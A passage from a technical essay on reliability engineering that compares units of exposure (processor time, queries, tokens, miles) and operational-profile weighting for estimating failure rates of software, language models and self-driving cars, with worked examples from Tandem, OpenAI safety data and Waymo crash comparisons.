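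The comparison has weaknesses. All four releases came from one company, and Wood adjusted the method along the way. For release 4, Wood also counted the hours of other test groups that were reporting many of the defects. For release 2, the model predicted 64 further defects and only 8 were found in the first year, though very few customers used it. For releases 2 and 3 combined, a modified model predicted 33 defects, and users found 28. Wood made these adjustments during testing, before customer results came in, but they show that execution time alone did not make the forecasts reliable.

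Wood also predicted only the number of defects left, not the failure rate that customers would see, because test time was hard to convert into time in use. The Tandem results therefore show that processor time is a good measure of how much testing has been done, but not that customers will see the same rate of failures per processor hour as the laboratory.

### Substitutes for processor time

Testers could not always measure processor time. Clock time is the simplest substitute, and Lyu notes that it is proportional to execution time as long as the program gets a constant share of the processor. On a shared computer that is busy by day and idle at night, a program may get much more execution time per clock hour at night.

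#### Transactions and commands

For large systems, Musa and Ackerman suggest measuring the average processor time per command or transaction and then counting the commands or transactions the program handles. A usage meter built into the product would let customers report their counts along with their failures. The counts track processor time as long as the average stays the same. If a bank's customers switch from checking balances to downloading years of statements, the meter will count the same number of transactions while the program uses far more processor time.

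Musa's later course material, *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, also allowed natural units such as runs, telephone calls and queries, which have the same weakness.

#### Test cases

Test cases were a poor unit of exposure at Tandem because they varied so much in length. Some sets of tests ran 100 cases in an hour, while some single tests took 24 hours and were more likely to find a defect. Testers ran many of the quick automated tests early, so after two weeks of testing release 3 they had completed 19% of the test cases but used only 10% of the processor time. Lyu raises the same objection to models that divide successful runs by total runs.

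Sheldon, Kavi and colleagues (1992) were more hopeful. In *Reliability Measurement*, they describe test-case intensity, the number of test cases per thousand lines of code, and suggest that it may predict reliability well when combined with an estimate of the program's complexity. Dividing by program size helps in comparing small programs with large ones, but a one-second test still counts the same as a 24-hour test.

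#### Staff effort

Trachtenberg's ranking gives some support to staff effort, counted in hours of testers' work, by placing it between computer time and calendar time. This is plausible because effort falls to zero on holidays, while calendar time keeps running. But staff effort also includes hours that testers spend writing tests, filling in reports and sitting in meetings, when the program may not be running. Lyu mentions a 2001 proposal by Huang and colleagues to build testing effort into growth models, with effort measured in staff time, test cases or execution time, depending on what the project has recorded.

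Any of these records can be poor. Ralph Brettschneider of Motorola, in comments printed by Sheldon and colleagues, considered confidence intervals around reliability predictions almost valueless. He thought software development had so many sources of abnormal variation, especially in test time, that an interval accounting for them would be too wide to be useful.

#### Code coverage

Coverage is the share of a program's code that the tests have run, counted for instance in lines or branches. Unlike the other substitutes, it measures how much of the program testers have tried rather than how long they have tested. Malaiya et al. (1994) argue that coverage must be related to reliability. Their main example is error-handling and recovery code, which rarely runs and is hard to test, but which very reliable systems depend on. A tester could run the program in normal conditions for thousands of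 hours without reaching this code.

In *Effect of Testing Techniques on Software Reliability Estimates*, Chen, Mathur and Rego found that the testing method changed the estimates from Musa's basic model. They concluded that reliability models should use other data from testing in addition to time.

Coverage is a useful addition to a growth model but does not work as the denominator of a failure rate. It stops at 100%, while failures can continue because the same line of code may work for one input and fail for another. Customers also can't express their own use in coverage. Coverage would provide almost no information about a language model, because the program performs much the same calculations whatever the query is about.

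### What processor time leaves out

If a payroll program always gives the same result for the same file, a tester who runs one file 1,000 times learns nothing after the first run. Spending the same amount of processor time on 1,000 different files could reveal many faults, yet the two tests have the same execution time.

Musa and Ackerman held that execution time reflects the stress on a program, provided that testers select inputs at random according to the operational profile. Testers seldom do this strictly, because repeating common inputs is a slow way to find bugs. They cut out repetition, so an hour of testing produces more failures than an hour of ordinary use.

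Engineers correct for the difference between testing and ordinary use with a test compression factor, the number of hours of use that one hour of testing represents. In Musa and Ackerman's example the factor is 2, so they expect half as many failures per hour in use as in testing. Malaiya cites Musa's estimates of 8 to 20, depending on how many different states the system can be in, and says the factor needs more research. With factors from 2 to 20, one failure per hour in the laboratory could mean anywhere from one every 2 hours to one every 20 hours in use.

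Musa conceded in *Software Reliability Modeling* that the only practical way to find the factor was to estimate it from a similar project in a similar test environment. He thought measurements of progress within one project were accurate without it. That is reasonable if the style of testing stays the same, because a constant factor cancels out when a tester compares one month with the next. The comparison fails if testers start with easy cases and move to unusual ones later.

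Wood checked one form of repetition at Tandem, where testers often reran old tests to make sure that a repair had worked and had not broken anything else. These reruns seemed less likely to find new defects, but counting each hour of reruns as half an hour made the prediction for release 1 worse. The predicted total rose from 133 defects to 159, when the true total was 134. The program had changed between the first run and the rerun, however, so this result does not apply to repeating a test on an unchanged program.

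Repetition does provide information when a language model's answers vary at random. A model asked the same question 1,000 times may answer correctly 999 times and fail once. Broadwater's repeated safety prompts relied on this. But a tester learns little from 1,000 answers to one question about the failure rate on other questions.

Failure rates measured in execution time also depend on the speed of the machine, as Musa and Ackerman point out. Malaiya gives the example of a program with 10,000 lines and 250 faults on a computer that carries out 70 million instructions per second. Removing nine-tenths of the faults takes 2,056 seconds of processor time, after which the program fails 0.028 times per second. On a computer twice as fast, removing them would take 1,028 seconds, and the program would then fail 0.056 times per second even though it had the same remaining faults. The failure rate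 per instruction would be the same on both machines.

### Growth models for machine learning

Programmers usually repair ordinary software one fault at a time, but developers of machine-learning systems are more likely to retrain the whole model, which changes many of its answers at once. *Quantitative assessment of machine learning reliability and resilience* (Faddi, da Mata and colleagues, 2024) applied growth models to such a system, an image classifier under deliberate attack.

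Zheng and colleagues describe how the researchers trained the classifier on 50,000 small labelled photographs from the public CIFAR-10 collection until it was accurate enough to deploy, for example 70% accurate. The researchers then added noise designed to fool the classifier to the collection's other 10,000 images. They mixed altered and clean images, counted the misclassifications and retrained the classifier on the mixture. They repeated the attack and retraining for about 30 rounds in all. A failure is a misclassified image, a repair is a retraining, and the growth model measures exposure in rounds.

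The rounds were not alike, since the strength of the noise and the mixture of two attack methods could vary. Faddi and colleagues therefore fitted models with covariates, which are recorded features of each round that may affect the number of failures. If h is the baseline hazard in a round, the hazard with covariates is

1 − (1 − h)^g, where g = exp(β1x1 + β2x2 + …)

and the x's are the features. The number g works as an amount of exposure. With h = 0.1, a round with g = 2 has a hazard of 0.19, exactly the chance of failing at least once in two ordinary rounds. The model is estimating from the data how many standard rounds each actual round was worth.

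Models with covariates described the discovery of misclassifications more accurately than models without them, as one would expect if a round is a poor unit by itself. The researchers fitted the models on 90% of the data and tested their forecasts on only the remaining 10%, about three rounds out of 30.

These models also assume a fixed number of failures, which testing would eventually use up. This makes sense for bugs in a program. It is harder to defend for a classifier that faces new attacks, because an attacker can keep making new images and an imperfect classifier will keep getting some of them wrong. A falling failure count can show that retraining is helping against these attacks, but it doesn't imply that the errors will run out.

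Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, extend the idea to AI agents. They count retraining, a change of policy or a tighter limit on what the agent may do as a repair, and suggest measuring exposure in miles, task-hours or tool calls (uses of another program, such as a search engine). Reliability growth models based on miles driven already exist for self-driving cars, but Pan and colleagues note that developers of AI systems rarely record exposure, so their failure counts usually cannot be converted into rates.

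An agent also changes in ways that old software did not. Its developer may replace the model, the instructions, the tools or the documents it searches, and test results for the old version may be weak evidence about the new one. Pan and colleagues would treat each lasting change a system makes to itself as a new version and retest the system. Such a change could suddenly raise the failure intensity, but both of Musa's growth formulas only allow it to fall.

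An agent's log would therefore need to record both the version and the exposure for every failure. A developer with logs of tool calls and task-hours could then repeat Wood's experiment on agents by fitting a growth model in each unit halfway through testing and checking which forecast was more accurate.

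## How the mix of inputs sets the failure rate

Execution time measures how long a program runs, regardless of what its users ask it to do. An unchanged program fails because a user sends an input it handles badly, so, as Lyu notes, its reliability can drop when people abruptly change how they use it.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, explains why such failures still look random. Testers don't know which inputs will trigger a fault or which inputs users will send. A language model's answers also vary at random, so each prompt has its own probability of failure, which may be far higher for some prompts than others.

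Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of these faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. The failure rate depends more on how often users reach each fault than on how many faults there are, so it describes a system together with its inputs, whatever the unit of exposure.

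### The operational profile

Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, described a system's inputs with an operational profile, which lists the kinds of task the system performs for its users and the probability of each.

Musa and Williams (2014), in *An Introduction to Software Reliability Engineering*, build an operational profile for a telephone-forwarding service. They identify who or what starts each task, list the tasks and ask experts to check the list. They then determine how often each task occurs and divide by the total to get its share of use. The frequencies come from the logs of an earlier release, from business data or, if neither is available, from estimates. Most systems need between 20 and several hundred tasks, and each task takes about half an hour of staff time to profile.

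A chatbot has no such fixed list of inputs. According to Zhao, its profile may need to cover users' intentions, languages, expertise and conversation histories, among other things. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) recommends grouping queries by features that predict difficulty, such as the type of task and the evidence available, so that queries in the same group are about equally hard.

### The mix formula

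Let p₁, p₂ and so on be the shares of queries of each kind, and f₁, f₂ and so on the probabilities that a query of each kind fails. The overall failure rate per query is

f = p₁f₁ + p₂f₂ + …

Suppose that 95% of queries are easy and fail 1 time in 100,000, while 5% are hard and fail 1 time in 100.

| Share of hard queries | Failures per 10,000 queries, from easy ones | Failures per 10,000 queries, from hard ones | Overall |
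|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.095 | 5 | 5.1 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 10 | 10.1 |

When the hard share rises from 5% to 10%, the failure rate nearly doubles, although the model and the unit are the same.

Counting tokens instead of queries would remove only part of the increase. If easy queries take 1,000 tokens and hard ones 10,000, the rate rises from about 350 to about 530 failures per billion tokens. This is an increase of about half instead of a near doubling, because each hard query now counts for more exposure. The increase would disappear only if hard queries were 1,000 times as long as easy ones, since they are 1,000 times as likely to fail.

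Pietrantuono, Popov and Russo (2020), in *Reliability Assessment of Service-based Software under Operational Profile Uncertainty*, use the same formula for web services. They assume that the share of each kind of request can change while the mix within each kind stays the same. If a chatbot's legal questions shift from parking fines to tax, the failure probability for legal questions may change, and the tester needs to divide them into narrower kinds.

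The mix can also determine which of two models looks more reliable. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, tested two of OpenAI's older models on two sets of reading questions. GPT-4o failed 9.1% of the yes/no questions and 44.8% of the high-school multiple-choice questions. The smaller GPT-4o-mini failed 11.0% and 18.0%. By the mix formula, GPT-4o has the lower failure rate only if more than about 93% of the questions are yes/no. GPT-4o's 44.8% is surprisingly high next to the smaller model's 18.0%, and may be partly due to how the test was run.

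### From the test mix to the use mix

Testers rarely want to copy the use mix exactly. In the worked example, a test of 10,000 queries in the use mix would include 500 hard ones and produce about 5 failures, too few to estimate the rate precisely. Testing 5,000 queries of each kind would produce about 50 failures. The raw rate would be 50 per 10,000, ten times too high, but the tester can correct it by keeping a separate exposure count for each kind.

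Suppose the test finds 50 failures among the hard queries and none among the easy ones. The measured failure rates are 1% and 0%, and weighting them by each kind's share in use gives 0.05 × 1% + 0.95 × 0% = 5 per 10,000, close to the true rate of 5.1. The tester can get the same estimate by weighting each result by its kind's share in use divided by that kind's share in the test. A hard failure then counts as 0.1 of a failure and an easy one as 1.9. Zhao describes this method, known as importance sampling, as a way to get a reliability estimate from a test designed to find failures.

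The test found no failures in 5,000 easy queries, but by the rule of three their failure rate could still be as high as 6 per 10,000, which would more than double the overall estimate. Leaving out a kind of query completely is a bigger problem, because reweighting can't make up for missing data.

A test split evenly between the two kinds of query has an advantage when the use mix is uncertain. If all 10,000 queries had succeeded, a test in the use mix would give an upper limit of 3 failures per 10,000, valid only while users kept to that mix. The even test would give a limit of 6 per 10,000, valid for any mix.

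Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, found a similar pattern in conventional programs by tracking how often each part of the code runs. In one example, a program runs a common section and then one of two branches, all three of equal length. If testers send 99% of runs down one branch and users divide theirs evenly, the upper limit on the failure rate rises 17-fold. If testers divide their runs evenly, the average limit does not rise, however users divide theirs. Bishop assumed that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its part of the code runs, and he noted that loops and subroutines usually make a perfectly even test impossible. Because testers learn little about a language model from code coverage, they would have to balance kinds of input instead.

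### Repeated and near-duplicate inputs

Suppose a tester collects 2,000 answers by asking 100 questions 20 times each. The information in those answers depends on how closely the answers to the same question agree. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if one answer's outcome does not help to predict the others and 1 if all the answers to a question succeed or fail together. With m answers per question, N answers are worth about

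N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The 2,000 answers are therefore worth 2,000 if ρ is 0, about 190 if ρ is 0.5 and only 100 if ρ is 1. If none of them failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 0.15% in the first case and about 3% in the last. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe a remedy proposed by Miller at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which widens the error bars when test items are related.

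Rewording a question can change whether a model answers it correctly. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of an older model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. A test with a single wording can therefore miss failures that other wordings would trigger. But testing 20 wordings of one question still reveals little about other questions, and the tester has to know how often users choose each wording to turn the results into a failure rate.

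Testers should keep duplicate queries in a usage log when calculating each kind of query's share of use. If 1,000 of 100,000 logged queries are the same question, that question makes up 1% of use, and deleting the copies would distort the estimated mix of inputs. But testers should not treat the copies as 1,000 independent tests of how the model handles questions of that kind.

### Accelerated tests

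Manufacturers often speed up testing by running products at high temperatures or voltages. Hong and colleagues consider how to do the same for AI systems. Because heat and voltage don't help with software, testers can instead use the system at a higher rate, give it harder inputs or put it in a harsher environment.

#### A higher rate of use

Hong and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will probably fail sooner if it drives 200 miles a day instead of 20. If conditions are otherwise the same, the failure rate per day rises tenfold while the rate per mile stays the same. Similarly, a tester can send a month's queries to a language model overnight and apply the failure rate per query to ordinary use, provided the faster pace does not overload the servers or change the mix of queries. A car that covers 200 miles a day may drive a larger share of those miles on motorways, so comparisons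 of crash rates need to adjust for the mix of roads.

#### Harder inputs

Hong and colleagues give the example of testing face recognition on identical twins. The failure rate on twins does not apply to the general public, but a tester who knows what share of users are twins can include them in the mix formula as a separate kind of input. Attacks devised by experts are harder to include because nobody knows how often users will try them.

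#### A harsher environment

Here the system faces conditions outside its training data, such as fog for a drone trained in clear weather. Test results carry over in the same way if the tester knows how often those conditions occur.

If the shares of each kind of input are unknown, the tester needs an acceleration factor, which is the failure rate in the test divided by the rate in normal use. Hong and colleagues call modelling this factor the key step. Musa's test compression factor is the equivalent for ordinary software.

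#### Acceleration factors for ChatGPT

Recent OpenAI data show how unstable the factor can be. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often ChatGPT produced several kinds of disallowed content in ordinary use. It also gives failure rates on "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. These are the figures for GPT-5.4.

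| Disallowed content | Failures per 100,000 responses in use | Failures per 100,000 responses to challenging prompts | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 13.7 | 16,900 | about 1,230 |
| Harassment | 63.4 | 21,000 | about 330 |
| Hate | 39.0 | 5,700 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 110.2 | 6,700 | about 60 |
| Extremism | 4.6 | 0 | none |

Both columns count responses, so the differences come mainly from the inputs. Sexual content was the most common of these failures in use but the third most common on the challenging prompts. The factor between the columns also changed between models. For hate, it was about 1,000 for GPT-5 and about 150 for GPT-5.4. Using GPT-5's factor to estimate GPT-5.4's rate of hate failures in use would have given a figure about seven times too low.

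Williams and colleagues tried to convert results on challenging prompts into failure rates in actual use, with a formula fitted to three earlier models. For help with non-violent crime, the formula predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 responses for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 11.4. They also tried having the new model write the next response in a representative sample of conversations with the previous model. This method predicted 12.0, and it was more accurate than the formula for six of the nine kinds of content.

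Prompts can be harder without coming from past failures. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five models recommended software packages that do not exist. All five did so more often on prompts written by a language model than on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers. The paper infers that the rate on forum questions is a lower limit for real use, but this holds only if real requests are at least as difficult as those questions, which the comparison does not test.

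### When the future mix is unknown

This reweighting depends on input shares that the tester may not know. A new product has no usage log, and an old log may be out of date because users change what they ask. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) attributed the gap between a system's predicted reliability and its reliability in a user trial to differences in the operational profile.

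Studies of conventional software disagree about how much errors in the profile affect reliability estimates. According to Pietrantuono and colleagues, Musa found that the error in the estimate was less than a fifth of the error in the profile in 99.4% of cases, while Cai and colleagues found that an inaccurate profile did affect the estimate. *A Case Study to Investigate Sensitivity of Reliability Estimates to Errors* simulated programs and found that the error in the estimate grew nonlinearly with the error in the profile.

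The mix formula may partly explain the disagreement. With two kinds of input, an error of Δ in the hard share changes the estimated failure rate by Δ × (f_hard − f_easy). If both kinds fail about equally often, even a large error makes little difference. In the worked example, hard queries fail 1,000 times as often as easy ones, so a five-point error is enough to double the estimated rate.

#### Ranges over plausible mixes

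A tester who can't justify a single mix can report a range. If the hard share could be from 2% to 15%, the failure rate in the worked example lies between 2.1 and 15.1 per 10,000. A buyer who expects mostly hard queries can see that the product is a poor fit.

*More Agents, More Reliable?* uses a method called the imprecise Dirichlet model to derive such ranges from a usage log. In effect, it adds a few imaginary queries to the log and calculates the hard share twice, first as if none of them were hard and then as if all of them were. If it adds two, a log with 1 hard query out of 20 gives a hard share between 4.5% and 13.6%, or 4.6 to 13.7 failures per 10,000. A log with 100 out of 2,000 gives 5.1 to 5.2 failures per 10,000. The second range is narrower because the log is longer, but it doesn't account for next year's users asking different questions.

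#### Re-estimation after deployment

Pietrantuono and colleagues propose to keep counting after release. The provider records how many inputs of each kind arrive and how many of them fail, then recalculates the overall rate. The separate counts also show why the overall rate has changed. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate on easy and hard queries by 20% each, and users respond by giving the model harder work, which raises the hard share from 5% to 10%. The overall rate rises from 5.1 to 8.1 per 10,000 even though the model has improved on both kinds. However, the counts will miss a new kind of input unless someone checks for inputs that fit none of the existing kinds.

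The OpenAI data give some idea of how fast a real mix changes. Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own release and from the previous one, GPT-5.2. The difference in conversations changed the estimated rate of each kind of failure by a factor of at most about 2.5. Larger errors came from differences between the simulation and the real product. In the worst case, Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 failures per 100,000 responses and the actual rate was 35.2.

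Predictions based on older public data were somewhat less accurate. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

These results cover consumer chats with one company's product and exclude business customers and conversations with file attachments. Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show what would happen after a sudden change in what models can do. They also found that failure rates typically varied more from week to week within a release than between releases, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of that variation. A provider that estimates its mix of inputs only once per release could therefore miss much of the change.

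## Miles as the unit of exposure for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have the longest public record that covers both an AI system's failures and its exposure. Since 2014, California has let companies test them on public roads with a human in the driver's seat. The state requires each company to report its cars' mileage and every disengagement, which is an exit from autonomous mode, whether the system hands over control or the test driver takes it. Most disengagements are not crashes.

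### Disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues analysed reports from Waymo, Cruise, Pony AI and Zoox for December 2017 to November 2019, using files from Zheng and colleagues' public repository. Together the four companies reported 479 disengagements. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021) studied the same period car by car in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*. Their totals allow a third unit, the car-month, or one month of testing by one car.

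| Company | Cars | Miles | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Per 100 car-months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 123 | 2,710,000 | 224 | 0.083 | 14.5 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1,279,000 | 154 | 0.120 | 7.4 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | 24.0 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | 20.7 |

By raw count, Pony AI looks best and Waymo worst. Per mile, Waymo has the lowest rate, and Zoox's is seven times as high. Per car-month, Cruise has the lowest rate, because each of its cars drove only about 600 miles a month, compared with about 1,700 for each of Waymo's.

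#### Monthly trends

To see whether the companies were improving, Pan and colleagues modelled each company's monthly count as

expected disengagements = miles × e^(α + βt),

where t is the month and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. Because miles enter as a plain multiplier, the model takes for granted that twice the miles bring twice the disengagements. A negative β means reliability growth per mile.

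| Company | Monthly change in rate | 95% interval after correction | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | −2.1% | −5.1% to +1.0% | 2.03 |
| Cruise | −7.0% | −9.1% to −4.7% | 1.09 |
| Pony AI | −13.6% | −20.4% to −6.2% | 2.99 |
| Zoox | +0.8% | −3.6% to +5.5% | 1.12 |

The correction matters most for Waymo. Its β is −0.021, with a standard error of 0.011 if disengagements are independent, so the estimate is 1.9 standard errors below zero and looks like modest progress. But Waymo's dispersion is 2.03, which means its monthly counts varied about twice as much as independent events would. Pan and colleagues therefore multiplied the standard error by the square root of 2.03, which gives 0.016 and puts the estimate only 1.3 standard errors below zero. Chance would produce a trend that strong about one time in five, so they advise continuing to monitor Waymo instead of reporting progress. The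 improvements at Cruise and Pony AI remain statistically significant after the correction.

Widening the error bars does not explain the extra variation. Pan and colleagues suggest that disengagements may cluster in certain months, or that the fleet or its routes changed.

#### Growth models for individual cars

Hong, Min and colleagues multiplied each car's daily mileage by a baseline rate per 1,000 miles that could change over the two years. They tried three growth curves for the baseline: Musa and Okumoto's logarithmic model, the Gompertz and the Weibull. They also fitted a spline, a flexible curve that follows the data without a fixed formula.

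Of the three models, Gompertz did best for Waymo and Cruise, Weibull for Pony AI, and the logarithmic model for Zoox, where it reduced to a constant rate of about 0.6 per 1,000 miles. Under the best model for each company, Waymo's rate fell from about 0.1 to 0.05, Cruise's from 0.2 to 0.05, and Pony AI's from 10 to 0.1. Pony AI's starting figure is fragile because every event in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day.

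Waymo's rate halves over 24 months in this analysis, a fall of 2.9% a month, while Pan and colleagues could not distinguish its trend from zero. The results are compatible because their interval comfortably includes both that fall and no change. The spline fitted Waymo's record clearly better than any of the three formulas, so a smooth decline is probably too simple a description.

Hong, Min and colleagues then tested whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengagements than others after allowing for mileage, and found almost no sign of it. Waymo's extra variation therefore probably comes from differences between months, as it would if a software release or a new route changed the whole fleet's rate at once. The test could have missed modest differences between cars, because Waymo's cars averaged fewer than two disengagements each and Cruise's about half of one.

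All these rates also depend on the test driver. A nervous driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and the count leaves out dangerous behaviour that nobody reacted to. Comparing companies is harder still because they drove in different conditions. Cruise and Zoox tested in dense parts of San Francisco, and the records don't include speeds or road types.

### Where and when the cars drive

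Hong and colleagues chose miles over calendar time for self-driving cars, but a mile downtown at midnight is riskier than a mile in a quiet suburb at noon. Researchers who compare robotaxis with human drivers therefore adjust the human crash rate, called the benchmark, to match where the robotaxis drive. *Dynamic Benchmarks* (2024), by Chen, Scanlon and colleagues, all Waymo employees, divides each area into cells of about 1.3 square kilometres. It then applies the mix formula with cells in place of kinds of query, weighting the human crash rate per mile in each cell by the share of Waymo's miles driven there.

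In San Francisco, the adjustment raised the human rate from 5.86 to 8.08 police-reported crashes per million miles, because Waymo's cars spent more of their time in crash-prone districts than human drivers did. A fleet with 7 crashes per million miles would look worse than human drivers before the adjustment and better after it. The adjustment raised the human rate by 14% in Phoenix's county and 21% in Los Angeles. For crashes with serious injuries, it raised the rate by 47% in San Francisco and did not change it in Los Angeles.

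The adjustment also changes as a service grows. Waymo drove most of its first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco in the Sunset, a district with relatively few crashes, and the adjusted human rate was then below the citywide rate. The adjusted rate rose above the citywide rate as the service spread to the northeast of the city.

Time of day matters less than location, at least in San Francisco. Waymo drove 40% of its miles there between 6:30 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 24% for human drivers, and crashes per mile are more frequent at night. Adjusting for time of day alone raised the human rate by 7% for police-reported crashes and 16% for crashes with an airbag deployment. Chen and colleagues could not adjust for time and location together, because the road-by-road mileage data don't include time of day. Human mileage data by weather don't exist either, although Waymo's cars stop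 driving in very heavy rain or fog and human drivers often do not.

The choice of reference area can matter more than any of these corrections. In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) counted human crashes and miles across each city's whole urbanised area. For San Francisco in 2022 they found 2.55 human crashes per million miles, less than half of Chen and colleagues' unadjusted figure for the county in the same year. Waymo's crash rate there was 35% lower than Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the whole period, but the same Waymo rate would be 81% lower than the adjusted county rate of 8.08. The larger area probably accounts for much of the gap, though the two studies also classified crashes and roads differently.

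Benchmarks from human ride-hailing are also disputed. Cruise compared its first million driverless miles with 5.6 million miles by human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who crashed once every 15,414 miles, or 65 times per million miles. That is eleven times the police-reported rate for the county. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind the figure made human drivers look worse than they were.

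### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo publishes and regularly updates its own comparison with human drivers. Through June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. The human benchmark leaves out freeways, adjusts for place as Chen and colleagues do, and allows for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that human drivers never report to the police. These are the rates for crashes in which anyone was hurt.

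| Area | Waymo's miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less frequent. Crashes with a serious injury or a death were 95% less frequent. There were 3 of them, compared with 58 expected at the human rate.

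The human crash rate differs more than threefold between cities, so a mile in one city is not equivalent to a mile in another for human drivers. Waymo's rate varies much less. Its injury crashes across the five cities have a dispersion of about 1.6, which is consistent with chance, since chance alone would give a value above 2.4 one time in twenty. Miles therefore work better as a unit for Waymo than for human drivers, at least when comparing whole cities. Waymo's rate is highest in Los Angeles, where the human rate is second-lowest. This suggests that the places where people crash most are not necessarily the hardest for the software.

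Crash rates also depend on how crashes are counted. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash per 200 miles, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi company records its own cars' miles and crashes, so the matching human rate counts crashed vehicles. In 2022 the United States had 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles but only 1.9 crashes, so using the crash figure would make a robotaxi fleet look almost twice as dangerous as it should.

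#### Outside checks and criticism

Teoh and colleagues checked the claim independently for 2021 to 2024. Federal rules made companies report even trivial contacts, so they read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police, counting doubtful cases as reportable. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million, which is 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but was based on two crashes.

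They could do this only for Waymo, because other companies publish little or no mileage and no national rule requires them to. They want companies to report miles by month and location. They also warn that beating the average human driver does not make a fleet safe, since the average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

Injury rates are also biased because a robotaxi often has nobody in it to injure. Nobody was aboard in 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the more serious crashes of driverless cars with those of human drivers and found that 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones involved an injury. Among driverless cars with someone aboard, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not the car is occupied, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury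 crashes. This is a good answer to the suggestion that empty cars explain most of the benefit, but the injury figures are still biased.

Quartz (2026) reported another objection, that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. The published rates therefore do not cover freeways. *From Stoplights to On-Ramps* (Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues) builds separate human benchmarks for freeways.

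### Hours, trips and cars that are standing still

Of the 64 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted, 28 happened while the car was stopped. A stopped car adds no miles but can still be hit, so hours on the road might be a better unit for this kind of crash. Neither their study nor Waymo's comparison gives a rate per hour.

Crashes per hour equal crashes per mile times average speed. If robotaxis and human drivers use the same streets in the same traffic, their speeds should be similar, so the comparison should be about the same in either unit. Comparisons between kinds of road can depend more on the unit. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on a freeway at 60 miles an hour, and three times per million miles on city streets at 18. The freeway has a third as many crashes per mile but slightly more per hour, with 60 per million hours against 54.

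A passenger choosing how to get home cares about the risk per trip, but a robotaxi also drives empty between customers, and Teoh and colleagues note that nobody publishes mileage split by whether a passenger is aboard. If 40% of Waymo's miles were empty, a five-mile ride would require 8.3 miles of driving. At Waymo's overall rate, that would mean 5.6 injury crashes per million rides, compared with 18.9 for human drivers making the same trip with no empty miles. The reduction would be 70% per trip instead of 82% per mile.

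By the same arithmetic, robotaxis with 18% of the human rate of injury crashes could drive about 5.6 miles for every human mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. Waymo greatly understates this margin when it writes that its service would have to raise total mileage by more than 80% to cause a net increase in crashes.

Rates per day are the least portable. In another update, Waymo estimated that it was preventing one serious-injury crash every eight days, but that figure holds only at the roughly 4 million miles a week it was then driving.

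#### Exposure without mileage

Jang estimated exposure for companies that publish no mileage by counting how often their cars are hit from behind. The car in front in a rear-end collision is often there by chance, so this count gives a rough idea of how much a fleet drives. Among human drivers, there is one striking car for every struck car. Driverless cars struck another car from behind 0.12 times for each time they were struck (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23).

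The method fails if robotaxis are unusually easy to hit, for instance because they brake abruptly. They would then appear to drive more than they do, and their striking rate would look too low. Teoh and colleagues' mileage data suggest the opposite for Waymo, whose cars were rear-ended 40% less often per mile than human drivers' cars, though the difference could be due to chance. Waymo's cars struck the car in front 91% less often per mile.

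### How many miles are enough

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million vehicle miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Estimating the fleet's rate to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

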